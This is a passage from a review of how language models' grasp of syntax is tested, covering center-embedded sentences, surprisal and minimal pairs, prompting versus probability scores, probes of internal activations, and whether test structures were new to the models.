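| Llama 3, 70B | 0 | .845 | .640 | .535 | .455 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 5 | .760 | .465 | .210 | .095 |

With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did far better than the people in Hardt's survey. Without examples, it did worse than the larger Llama at every depth beyond one. Examples made that Llama model less accurate, so the ranking of the models depends on the prompt. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, scored almost zero even at depth one, possibly because it did not produce answers in the required form.

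Hardt also classified some of GPT-4's errors. Ten were wrong answers at depth two without examples, and all ten had the right subject but the wrong object. The sentence has only three nouns, so the answer must usually have been "the driver saw the teacher". GPT-4 apparently identified who did the seeing but chose the first noun as the one seen. This evidence may be unreliable, because the same table lists ten errors for a setting in which Hardt reports perfect accuracy.

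The high scores with examples may be due to a shortcut. Hardt points out that a model could take the nearest noun to the left of the verb as the subject and the next nearest as the object. For "saw", this correctly gives "driver" and "student". The shortcut works for the innermost verb at every depth.

To test for this, Hardt asked about the next verb out. For "Who hit who?" in the same sentence, the two nearest nouns are still "driver" and "student", but the correct answer is "the student hit the teacher". A model could still succeed by counting back a fixed number of words, so Hardt also ran a version in which some nouns had an adjective, such as "young student". This changes the number of words to skip. GPT-4's scores on the second question were as follows:

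| Examples in the prompt | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 2, some adjectives | Depth 3, some adjectives | Depth 4, some adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .165 | .015 | .000 | .045 | .010 | .005 |
| 5 | .905 | .980 | .410 | .995 | .740 | .260 |
| 10 | .950 | .980 | .335 | .915 | .830 | .150 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | .435 | .870 | .990 | .600 |

GPT-4 could not have reached its scores at depths two and three using only the two-nearest-nouns shortcut. It probably was not counting words either, since it did nearly as well at those depths with adjectives once it had enough examples.

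However, neither test rules out the possibility that models were counting nouns. The examples in a prompt always asked about the same clause as the test item, at the same depth. At depth two, the answer to the second question is therefore always the second noun, the verb and the first noun, with or without adjectives. At depth three, it has the third noun and then the second. Five examples could be enough for a model to pick up this pattern and copy it without understanding relative clauses.

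At depth four, scores varied widely with the number of examples. Without adjectives, GPT-4's score rose from .435 with 20 examples to .840 with 25, then fell to .690 with 30. With 200 sentences per setting, sampling error is about five to seven percentage points either way, so the choice of test sentences alone can't explain these changes. The particular examples in the prompt may have mattered.

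Hardt suggests that GPT-4 may have already learned the grammatical rule and that the examples clarify the task. To test this explanation, researchers could prompt a model with examples at depths one and two, then ask it about sentences at depths three and four. They could also mix questions about different clauses in the same prompt, so that no fixed position always gives the right answer.

Hardt also tested GPT-4 on the missing-verb illusion. Half the sentences were complete, and the others lacked a verb, as in "The teacher the student the driver saw is happy". With up to five examples, GPT-4 was at or near chance in telling them apart. With ten, its accuracy was .835 at depth two, .665 at depth three and .590 at depth four. Hardt considers this notably better than human performance. However, the people in the original experiment rated how acceptable the sentences were, while GPT-4 had examples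 to learn from and could have solved the task by checking whether there were as many verbs as nouns.

### Examples without nested clauses

Amouyal and colleagues avoided the problem of matching examples by giving models solved questions whose sentences had none of the structures under test. They wrote 40 sets of nested sentences, all of depth two. GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025, chose the right answer 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 90%, the largest Llama model 88%, and people 32.3%.

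These models therefore didn't need to see the pattern first. But the questions were all about the innermost clause, as in "Who did the student like?" The two-nearest-nouns shortcut answers every one of them correctly, so the 98% doesn't prove that the models connected all three verbs with their subjects. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a model has the whole sentence available while it answers.

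Double center embedding was no longer one of the harder structures for GPT-5. The model got only 46.8% right on sentences that lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers tend to say yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer, but the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that a large working memory helps with nesting but not with giving up a mistaken interpretation.

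### When the meaning offers a clue

A model can also guess who did what from the meanings of the words. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", the cat is more likely than the dog to have meowed, and dogs often chase cats. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) presents CenterBench, a test designed to measure how much models depend on such clues. It has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth from one to six, for a total of 360.

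GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A program made the implausible ones by giving each noun a verb that suits another noun in the sentence. Horses neigh and elephants trumpet, so one result is "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted".

There are six questions about each noun, or 9,720 in total. This is an improvement on asking about a single clause, because no one position in the sentence always contains the answer. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the questions include the following:

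| Difficulty | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | What did the mailman do? | startle the dog |
| Easy | Who startled the dog? | the mailman |
| Medium | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 |
| Medium | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked |
| Hard | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog |
| Hard | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked |

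The easy questions ask who did what, so they are the most direct test of whether a model has understood the structure. Madhusudan and colleagues tested models from three companies, all from early 2025 or before, with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The percentages of correct answers for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how much depends on the type of question:

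| Questions | Depth | Plausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Easy | 2 | 88.4 | 99.5 | 81.8 | 93.4 |
| Easy | 4 | 87.0 | 97.4 | 53.0 | 93.4 |
| Easy | 6 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 44.5 | 73.3 | 51.2 | 58.3 |
| Hard | 2 | 47.3 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 71.7 |
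| Hard | 4 | 23.8 | 67.7 | 24.2 | 72.4 |
| Hard | 6 | 18.0 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 60.8 |

Without reasoning, Claude did almost as well on implausible sentences as on plausible ones at depth one, but the gap on the easy questions grew to 38 points at depth six. DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also had larger gaps on deeper sentences. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models increasingly rely on meaning instead of structure as sentences become more complex.

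They also report a median gap of 26.8 percentage points for Claude across all depths and question types, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed scores. Averaged over the six depths, Claude's gap is 22 points on the easy questions and less than one point on the medium and hard ones, or about 8 points overall. Plausibility seems to matter a lot on the easy questions and hardly at all on the rest.

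The gap for the three models combined is only 1.8 points on questions like "What did the entity that was startled do?" This is puzzling because such questions also ask who did what, though in a more roundabout way. If the models were relying on typical behaviour, doing so should have helped them here too.

The large gap may be partly explained by wording, since the plausible and implausible sentences use different words. Many of the implausible ones have long verb phrases like "delivered mail to" and "took food orders from", and when several appear in a row, it is harder to tell where one ends and the next begins. That difficulty would also increase with depth. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, which is reasonable for the choice of verbs but not for their length. Swapping the nouns within a sentence, so that "the mouse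 that the cat chased" becomes "the cat that the mouse chased", would keep the words the same.

At least some errors look like guesses based on meaning. In one implausible sentence, a bicycle orbited an ambulance, which "cycled around" a train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", even with reasoning turned on.

Madhusudan and colleagues also asked 24 people the questions and found no consistent effect of plausibility, but the study was too small to show that people differ from models in this respect. It used eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each depth from one to four, and a different three people answered six questions about each sentence. On the plausible sentences, accuracy fell from 83% at depth one to 39% at depth three, then rose to 72% at depth four. Each figure is based on only 18 answers, so the rise amounts to six more correct answers,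 given by different people about a different sentence.

### Questions about causes

With reasoning, Claude correctly answered 91.9% of the easy questions about implausible sentences of depth six, but only 60.8% of the hard ones. Madhusudan and colleagues take the low scores on hard questions as a sign that reasoning cannot fully overcome "fundamental structural processing limitations". But Claude with reasoning scored only 58.3% on the hard questions about implausible sentences of depth one, where it should have scored much higher if nesting were the main obstacle.

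The more likely problem is that the expected answers depend on more than the grammar. "The dog that the mailman startled barked" identifies which dog barked. It suggests, but does not state, that the dog barked because the mailman startled it. In "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", there is even less reason to assume that the neighing caused the trumpeting. CenterBench nevertheless treats each event as a cause of the next. A model that parsed the sentence correctly could answer that no earlier event led to the trumpeting, and CenterBench would mark it wrong.

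The hard questions also require longer answers as the depth increases. At depth six, a chain of six events supposedly led to the first noun's action, and leaving one out can make the answer wrong. Without reasoning, Claude's score on the hard questions about plausible sentences fell from 44.5% at depth one to 18.0% at depth six, but the longer answers may account for part of this decline.

The medium questions have a similar weakness. For "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case", the expected number of entities is three, but all the reasoning models answered four because they counted the case. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this to overthinking or overconfidence, but the models' answer is defensible, since a legal case can count as an entity. The questions about who did what measure a model's understanding of nested clauses better than the medium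 or hard ones do.

### What written reasoning adds

On the easy questions about implausible sentences of depth six, reasoning more than doubled Claude's score, from 43.0% to 91.9%. Gemini's rose from 32.7% to 69.0%, and DeepSeek's from 20.1% to 68.8%. The DeepSeek scores compare two related models, V3 without reasoning and R1 with it. The researchers ran the reasoning versions only once, because of the cost, and averaged ten runs of the others. The differences are far too large to come from variation between runs.

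Reasoning probably helps because a model can work through the sentence in steps. It can list the nouns and verbs, match the last noun with the first verb, cross both off and repeat. This is the last-in, first-out procedure described in the first section, with the written text as the memory. A person could do the same with pencil and paper, so a fair comparison would allow it. Neither the students in Milan nor the people in the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues had that option.

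Reasoning can also lower a model's score. On plausible sentences of depth one, Gemini's score on the easy questions fell from 97.2% to 80.0% with reasoning. Amouyal and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning varied widely among small models. On double center embedding, it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 61 points but lowered that of Alibaba's smallest Qwen model by 27. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference for GPT-5 and o3, since both already scored 98% at the low setting.

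The models also used different amounts of reasoning on the same question. For one implausible sentence of depth four, they had to work out who read a mailman his rights. Claude found the correct answer, the teacher, in 601 tokens. DeepSeek found it after 3,498 tokens of repetitive reasoning. Gemini replied that nobody in the sentence had directly done so.

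## How the answer is obtained: sentence probabilities, prompts and internal readouts

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, gave a language model 24 sentences like "John promised Mary to leave" and checked whether it identified John as the person leaving. Its accuracy on these sentences was 50% with one way of obtaining the answer and 96% with another.

Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, ask it a question in a prompt, or look for the answer in the numbers it computes before producing output. These methods can give completely different results, and each has different sources of error.

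### Adding up surprisal

Comparing probabilities doesn't require the model to understand a task. The first section multiplied the probabilities of the words to get the probability of a sentence. The product soon becomes tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

This sum is the sentence's log-probability. It is negative because every probability is below 1. Surprisal is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so an unlikely word has a high surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability.

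Here is a minimal pair with invented numbers. The two sentences share their first six words and differ only in the verb at the end:

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| cat | 1/512 | 9 |
| that | 1/32 | 5 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 |
| dogs | 1/256 | 8 |
| chase | 1/64 | 6 |
| meows (grammatical) | 1/128 | 7 |
| meow (ungrammatical) | 1/256 | 8 |

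The shared words add up to 33 bits, so the totals are 40 bits for the grammatical sentence and 41 for the ungrammatical one. The grammatical sentence is twice as probable, so the model passes. Minimal-pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the grammatical sentence is more probable. Guessing gives 50%. A difference of 1 bit counts as much as a difference of 20.

BLiMP, the set of 67,000 English pairs described in the section on templates, uses this measure. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models and found an average BLiMP score of 72%. The median was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for six other categories. Many of the models in the review are small and old, so the average is weak evidence of how well current models perform.

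### Length, rare words and unlikely meanings

The comparison works because the two sentences are almost identical. If the ungrammatical sentence were instead "The cats meows", with surprisals of 3, 10 and 11 bits, its total would be 24 bits. It would then be 65,536 times as probable as the grammatical "The cat that the dogs chase meows", mainly because it is four words shorter.

Real differences can be even larger. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that GPT-2 made one of two sentences 146 trillion times as probable as the other. One was the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and the other was a much longer grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. The paper says the long sentence was more probable, but its argument only makes sense if the short, ungrammatical one was.

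Dividing the total by the number of words reduces the effect of length. In the invented example, the grammatical sentence averages 5.7 bits per word and "The cats meows" averages 8, so the grammatical sentence now has the better score.

Averaging does nothing about rare words. If "ocelot" has a surprisal of 17 bits where "cat" has 9, "The ocelot that the dogs chase meows" totals 48 bits. The ungrammatical sentence about the cat, with 41 bits, is then 128 times as probable, and both have seven words. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, test a score that corrects for both problems:

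score = average over all words of [log P(word | words before it) − log P(word)]

The last term is the word's log-probability in text generally. If "ocelot" is 8 bits rarer than "cat", subtracting this term removes the entire 8-bit disadvantage.

Neither correction deals with unlikely meanings. GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain such results by treating a sentence's probability as depending on how likely someone is to express its message and whether they make an error in doing so. In a good minimal pair, both sentences express the same message, so only the error should make their probabilities differ.

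Across 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, they found that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, though the correlation was weaker when the sentences were further apart in meaning. This partly answers the question, left open in the section on templates, of whether odd sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers" are safe to use. An odd meaning evidently lowers the probability of both sentences. But the two probabilities could rise and fall together without changing by the same proportion, so the correlation doesn't prove that the effect of the oddness cancels out exactly.

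Word frequency can also affect a proper minimal pair, because "meow" and "meows" are not equally common. A model that always favours "meow" would fail the pair in the table and pass "The cats that the dog chases meow". If half the subjects are singular and half plural, this model scores 50%, the same as guessing.

### Surprisal at the critical words

SyntaxGym, an online platform for testing language models, measures surprisal only at the words where a grammatical difference should appear. This helps when the two sentences being compared also differ earlier on. In "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The key to the cabinet are", the total surprisals also include the difference between "keys" and "key", which is unrelated to agreement. Measuring surprisal only at "are" excludes that difference.

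SyntaxGym includes two tests of center embedding from Hu, Gauthier and colleagues. They check whether a model predicts the verbs in the reverse order of their subjects. An invented example is the pair "The bridge that the engineer designed collapsed" and "The bridge that the engineer collapsed designed". A model passes if the two verbs are less surprising in the first sentence. Both sentences contain the same words, so sentence length and general word frequency don't affect the comparison.

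The effects of meaning do not cancel out. Engineers design things, so a model might assign a high probability to "designed" right after "engineer" without connecting "bridge" to "collapsed". Some tests have a second version with extra words before the critical ones, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by relying on neighbouring words.

Each center-embedding item has two versions and one predicted difference, so guessing gives 50%. Most of the other tests require several predicted differences to hold at once, and guessing averages about 25% over the whole set. A score of 50% is therefore at chance on center embedding but about twice chance overall.

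### Asking the model

A prompt produces an answer that people can read, but it also adds demands that have nothing to do with the rule under test:

| Method | What counts as correct | Score from guessing | Demands besides syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of whole sentences | The grammatical sentence is more probable | 50% | None, but word frequency and meaning can interfere |
| Surprisal at critical words | Every predicted difference appears | 50% for center embedding, about 25% overall | None, but meaning can interfere |
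| Yes-or-no judgement | The reply matches the linguist's label | 50% if half the sentences are grammatical | Knowing what "grammatical" means and where to draw the line |
| Question about the sentence | The reply names the right person or event | Depends on the number of candidates | Understanding the question and replying in the required form |
| Free rewriting | The new sentence has the right form throughout | Near 0, unless copying the input works | Following the instruction and writing the whole sentence |

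The methods also differ in how much syntax they require. Answering "Who smiled?" doesn't require detecting a wrong verb ending, and a model can choose the right ending without identifying who smiled. Rewriting a sentence, as in the Japanese honorific test, requires both analyzing the sentence and producing the correct form. Translating a sentence into a logical form requires even more, because the model must also use a notation correctly and its output is scored by exact match.

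The guessing rate can change within a single test. A model that answers Hardt's "Who saw who?" by picking two people from the sentence has two possible answers at depth one and twenty at depth four. Accuracy from pure guessing would fall from 50% to 5%, which could explain part of any decline with depth.

### A dispute over eighty sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, all now obsolete, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used ten sentences for each of eight grammatical phenomena and asked each model about each sentence ten times. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical. One of the center-embedded sentences begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and ends "was stolen later". It is ungrammatical because it has no verb,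 such as "won", to go with "the athlete".

Overall accuracy was 57%, and 74.7% of the answers were "yes". The published figures for each model make it possible to calculate how often it was right about each kind of sentence, in percent:

| Model | "Yes" answers | Correct overall | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
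| davinci3 | 89.1 | 55.6 | 94.7 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0 | 57.0 | 82.0 | 32.0 |

davinci3 looks excellent on grammatical sentences only because it said "yes" to nearly everything. It accepted 94.7% of the grammatical sentences and 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones, a difference of 11 percentage points. For davinci2 the difference was 18 points.

The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same question ten times, they gave their less frequent answer 1.8 times on average. Eighty native speakers, ten for each phenomenon, were more consistent and far better at rejecting ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

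Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the prompt also tests a model's grasp of the term "grammatically correct". They gave each of the eighty sentences a counterpart that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the two probabilities. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect for every phenomenon except center embedding. The lower a sentence's surprisal relative to its counterpart, the more people tended to accept it (correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3).

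They then repeated the prompting experiment with the exact instructions people had seen, which asked for the letter C or N. davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. The two davinci models are therefore the clearest case of models that pass by one method and fail by another.

Center embedding was hard for people too, with an accuracy of 47.1%. That fits the missing-verb illusion described in the previous section, in which readers accept a sentence that lacks its middle verb. The models' poor result may simply reflect sentence length, because comparing total probabilities tends to favor shorter sentences. If the counterpart of the trophy sentence restores "won", the grammatical sentence is one word longer. Suppose "won" has a surprisal of 10 bits. The complete sentence is then more probable only if leaving out "won" makes the remaining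 words more than 10 bits more surprising in total.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that people judge sentences without needing a counterpart for comparison. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best threshold they could find classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as the prompted judgements.

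They also found a mistake in the scoring of the new prompts. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had counted a model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct "C". A person is unlikely to answer that way, but one example doesn't show how many scores would change.

The threshold result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leivada and colleagues used total surprisal. Any threshold on the total tends to reject long sentences and accept short ones, whatever their grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tried the corrections for length and word frequency on GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The corrections helped somewhat, but no score had an AUC above 0.75. The same models got about 80% of minimal pairs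 right.

Leivada and colleagues are right that success on pairs doesn't give a model a way to judge a single sentence. But a model may know the rule even if no probability threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well, because probability also reflects how likely the message is. The same problem affects a smaller study of center embedding by Wang (2025), *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 assigned different surprisals to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but the division was less sharp than in people's judgements. Wang takes this as a sign that the models confuse rare structures with ungrammatical ones, but it could equally be a limitation of surprisal as a measure.

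### A grammaticality signal inside the model

Output probabilities mix grammar with everything else that makes a sentence likely, but a model might still keep the two apart internally. To find out, researchers can train a probe, as in the Greek study of word order. A linear probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the model's numbers for a word or sentence at one layer. Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the model. A positive z means "yes", and the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into the probability of "yes". For example, if a layer has two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability of "yes" is 0.82. Real models have thousands of numbers per layer. Researchers keep probes this simple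 so that a probe's success reflects information already in the model, not the probe's own calculation.

Wang and colleagues trained such a probe to recognise grammatical sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, then made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe learned to tell the originals from the copies using the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence. They then tested it on BLiMP, SyntaxGym and a collection of single sentences labelled by linguists, where the errors are subtler.

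In six models with one to nine billion parameters, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the average log-probability per word did. Probability did better on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible. The probe was evidently not just a copy of the model's probability estimate.

The signal also carried over to other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on English had an AUC of 0.70 on Japanese sentences, compared with 0.59 for probability, and 0.83 on Swedish, compared with 0.66. On Dutch minimal pairs, though, probability was slightly more accurate (86% against 84%). The model's internal states therefore contain some of the information needed to judge a single sentence, even when a threshold on probability can't recover it. This answers part of the objection from Leivada and colleagues, although an AUC of 0.70 is far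 from reliable.

### Probes that find sentence structure

Other probes look for the structure itself. In "The cat that the dogs chase meows", a tree of grammatical relations links "cat" directly to "meows", although four words separate them. A structural probe transforms the model's numbers so that words close together in the tree also have similar numbers:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

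The left side is the squared distance between the two words after the transformation B, which the probe learns from sentences with known trees. The researcher then connects the words with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many of those links are correct.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether syntax probe scores predict how well a model does on grammar tests. They trained three kinds of probe on each of 32 models of up to eight billion parameters and compared the probe scores with BLiMP accuracy. None of the three predicted overall accuracy to a statistically significant degree. A structural probe score 10 percentage points higher was associated with BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher.

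The one exception was the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to, where models with better structural probe scores did significantly better. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this means much, because their comparison probe, trained on word meanings instead of syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. With many categories and several probes, some correlations are likely to arise by chance.

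They also compared success sentence by sentence on four difficult tests of agreement and gaps. For most models, on three of the tests, the probe finding the crucial link and the model choosing the right sentence coincided only about 40–60% of the time. A probe could find the link between a subject and its verb in a sentence where the model preferred the wrong verb, or miss the link where the model preferred the right one.

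The published figures for the structural probe correspond to a correlation of about 0.28 across the 32 models, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57, so the true correlation could be zero or moderate. Many of the models are also different sizes of the same design, so there are fewer than 32 independent cases. Even a moderate correlation would be too weak to justify using a probe score in place of a grammar test.

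Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that structural probes tend to link nearby words, whether or not they are grammatically connected. In simple templated sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.4. The probes also did worse on the innermost verb of center-embedded sentences as the depth increased, although that verb comes right after its subject. Someone using such a probe to test nesting might mistake the probe's errors for the model's.

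### Promised or told

The opposite problem arises when a probe does better than the model. Lu and colleagues compare "John told Mary to leave", where Mary leaves, with "John promised Mary to leave", where John does. The verb determines who leaves, a relation linguists call control. Choosing the nearest noun before "to leave" gives the right answer with "told" but the wrong one with "promised".

They wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, and tested seven models. In the paraphrase task, they prompted the model to choose which of two descriptions fits the sentence better, one with John leaving and one with Mary leaving. They took the description with the higher probability as the model's answer. In a question task, they asked the model who is understood to leave. They also trained linear probes to identify the right person from the model's internal activations.

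On the paraphrase task, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B got 23 of the 24 "told" sentences right but only 14 of the 24 "promised" sentences (.583). A probe got all 24 "promised" sentences right. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes who leaves but falls back on the nearest noun when it produces an answer. They argue that the order of the answer options can't explain the gap. The evidence they give in the text, however, comes from a much smaller model. Their full results for Qwen3-14B point the other way:

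| How the answer was obtained | "Promised" sentences | "Told" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive scoring | .500 | .917 |
| Paraphrases | .583 | .958 |
| Question | .792 | .833 |
| Choice between options, both orders averaged | .938 | .896 |
| Choice of option label, both orders averaged | .958 | .917 |
| Best probe | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, Qwen3-14B did slightly better on "promised" than on "told", which a model relying on the nearest noun could not do. Much of the apparent gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs therefore seems to come from the format of the paraphrase task.

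The perfect probe score also overstates how well a typical probe does, because it is the highest score from about 200 probes, covering 40 layers and five ways of combining the numbers for different words. If 200 probes guessed independently on 24 sentences, the best would typically get 18 or 19 right, so luck alone would not produce a perfect score.

A probe might also succeed by recognising the verb. All eight German "promised" sentences use *versprach*, so a probe could learn that this word goes with the first person named. When Lu and colleagues tested the probe only on verbs missing from its training, its accuracy fell from 1.000 to .889, which is still good but below what the model achieved with both orders averaged. In the six smaller models, the probes on "promised" sentences depended heavily on familiar verbs, so their scores are poor evidence that those models had encoded the rule.

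With 24 sentences of each type, each sentence accounts for about four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the .583 is about .39 to .76, even before accounting for the repeated verbs.

A more direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects is to change the model's internal activations and see whether its answers change. Lu and colleagues tried this with the smallest Qwen3 model, which answered only 25% of the "promised" questions correctly even though its best probe scored .903. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had identified corrected none of the wrong answers. Copying in activations from another sentence corrected some, but this worked best ten layers after the layer where the probe was most accurate. The model was therefore not using the information in the form the probe detected to choose its answer.

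Few studies run such experiments. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 85% of the probing studies reported finding syntactic information, but only 19% of all the studies reviewed intervened in a model to test what effect that information had.

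## Whether the structure was new to the model

SLOG's training set has no sentences like "The cat that froze smiled", in which a relative clause describes the subject. But T5 had already learned from about a trillion tokens of web text, a stage called pretraining, and such clauses are common in ordinary English. If T5 gets the sentence right, it may have extended a rule from the SLOG examples, or it may have already learned the whole pattern during pretraining.

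Whether a structure was new to the model makes no difference to most users, since a model that learned a rule from a million examples still has the rule. It matters to anyone asking whether a model can apply a rule beyond the structures it learned from. Not knowing whether the structure was new also makes successes harder to interpret than failures. If a model fails on a structure that probably appeared thousands of times in its training data, lack of exposure is unlikely to be the reason.

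Researchers have four ways of making a structure, or at least part of it, new to a model:

| Approach | What should be new | Kind of language | What a success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose rare structures | Clauses nested more deeply than people write | Natural | The model extends nesting past familiar depths |
| Invent words | A word in a known structure | Natural, except for the word | The model's grasp of the structure is not tied to particular words |
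| Control the training text | A construction missing from all the training data | Natural | The model worked out the construction from other sentences |
| Invent the rules | The grammar itself | Mostly formal, like a programming language | The model can follow a rule it has only just received |

### Structures that people hardly ever write

Deep center embedding is the best candidate for a rare structure. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples of multiple center embedding from seven European languages, including English, German and Latin. None went beyond three levels, and spoken language had practically no examples. None had a relative clause with a missing object inside another clause of the same kind, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". All of Hardt's test sentences from depth two onwards are of this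 type. By these counts, a model that correctly answers questions about sentences with four levels has gone well beyond what people write.

However, a structure that is missing from 119 examples may still exist in a much larger collection. Suppose it accounts for one sentence in 100 million. At 20 tokens per sentence, the three trillion tokens of the Dolma corpus would contain 150 billion sentences, and the number of this type would be

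150,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 1,500

That could be enough for a model to learn something from.

Larger counts don't settle the matter. In *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) parsed Wikipedia and news text in 17 languages, with 214 million sentences in German alone. They found no depth at which nesting stopped. Among sentences with at least eight nested clauses, the depth was about what a random arrangement of the same clauses would give, so writers don't seem to avoid depth itself. But the languages did not include English, and the count combines center embedding with the much easier right-branching kind. Some of the deepest "sentences" were badly processed tables.

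The other weakness is that linguists have discussed these sentences for decades, and their papers are online. Karlsson's abstract gives the sentence about the rat as an example of what does not occur, so any model trained on that web page has had such a sentence in its training data. Test sets are online too, including CenterBench, which has sentences with up to six levels of nesting. If a model was trained after a test appeared, its training data may include the test's sentences, possibly with the answers. Researchers can reduce this risk by generating new sentences with deeper nesting than any published example.

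The other structures in these tests are too common to assume they were new to the model. Quotations are common in novels and newspapers, and reordered sentences are common in Korean online conversations.

### Invented words

"Hedgehog" as an object is new to a network trained only on COGS, because the training set contains the word just once, as a subject. But T5's pretraining text almost certainly included sentences about people seeing or liking hedgehogs.

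In 2022, researchers repeated the test with "hedgehog" and similar words replaced by strings like "bahufowu", which they had checked were absent from T5's pretraining text. In another version, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, represented at first by random numbers. They also tested the new words in the position where the training set had shown them, to find out how much of the difficulty came from the words themselves. The scores for T5, in percent, were as follows:

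| Form of the test words | All COGS generalisation items | Word in a new position | Word in a familiar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 83 | 96 | 97 |
| Invented strings | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
| New tokens | 32 | 37 | 79 |

The researchers concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, by 14 to 19 points when measured with the strings and by about 51 when measured with the new tokens. But the last column suggests that strings like "bahufowu" were harder for T5 in both positions, since it did no better with them in the familiar position than in the new one. Only the new tokens caused a further drop in the new position.

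The new tokens are an odd test, though, because a smaller T5 scored 75% with them without pretraining but only 28% after full pretraining. Pretraining may have made it harder for the model to fit a new token into its existing vocabulary. The invented strings are more like the unfamiliar words a person meets, and T5 handled them fairly well.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports the same contrast in an extended version of the experiment. Replacing the words greatly lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining.

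Remembered English sentences can't explain all of the benefit of pretraining. Orhan (2021) found in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* that pretraining only on other languages, or even only on program code, also raised scores on the English COGS test. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered them.

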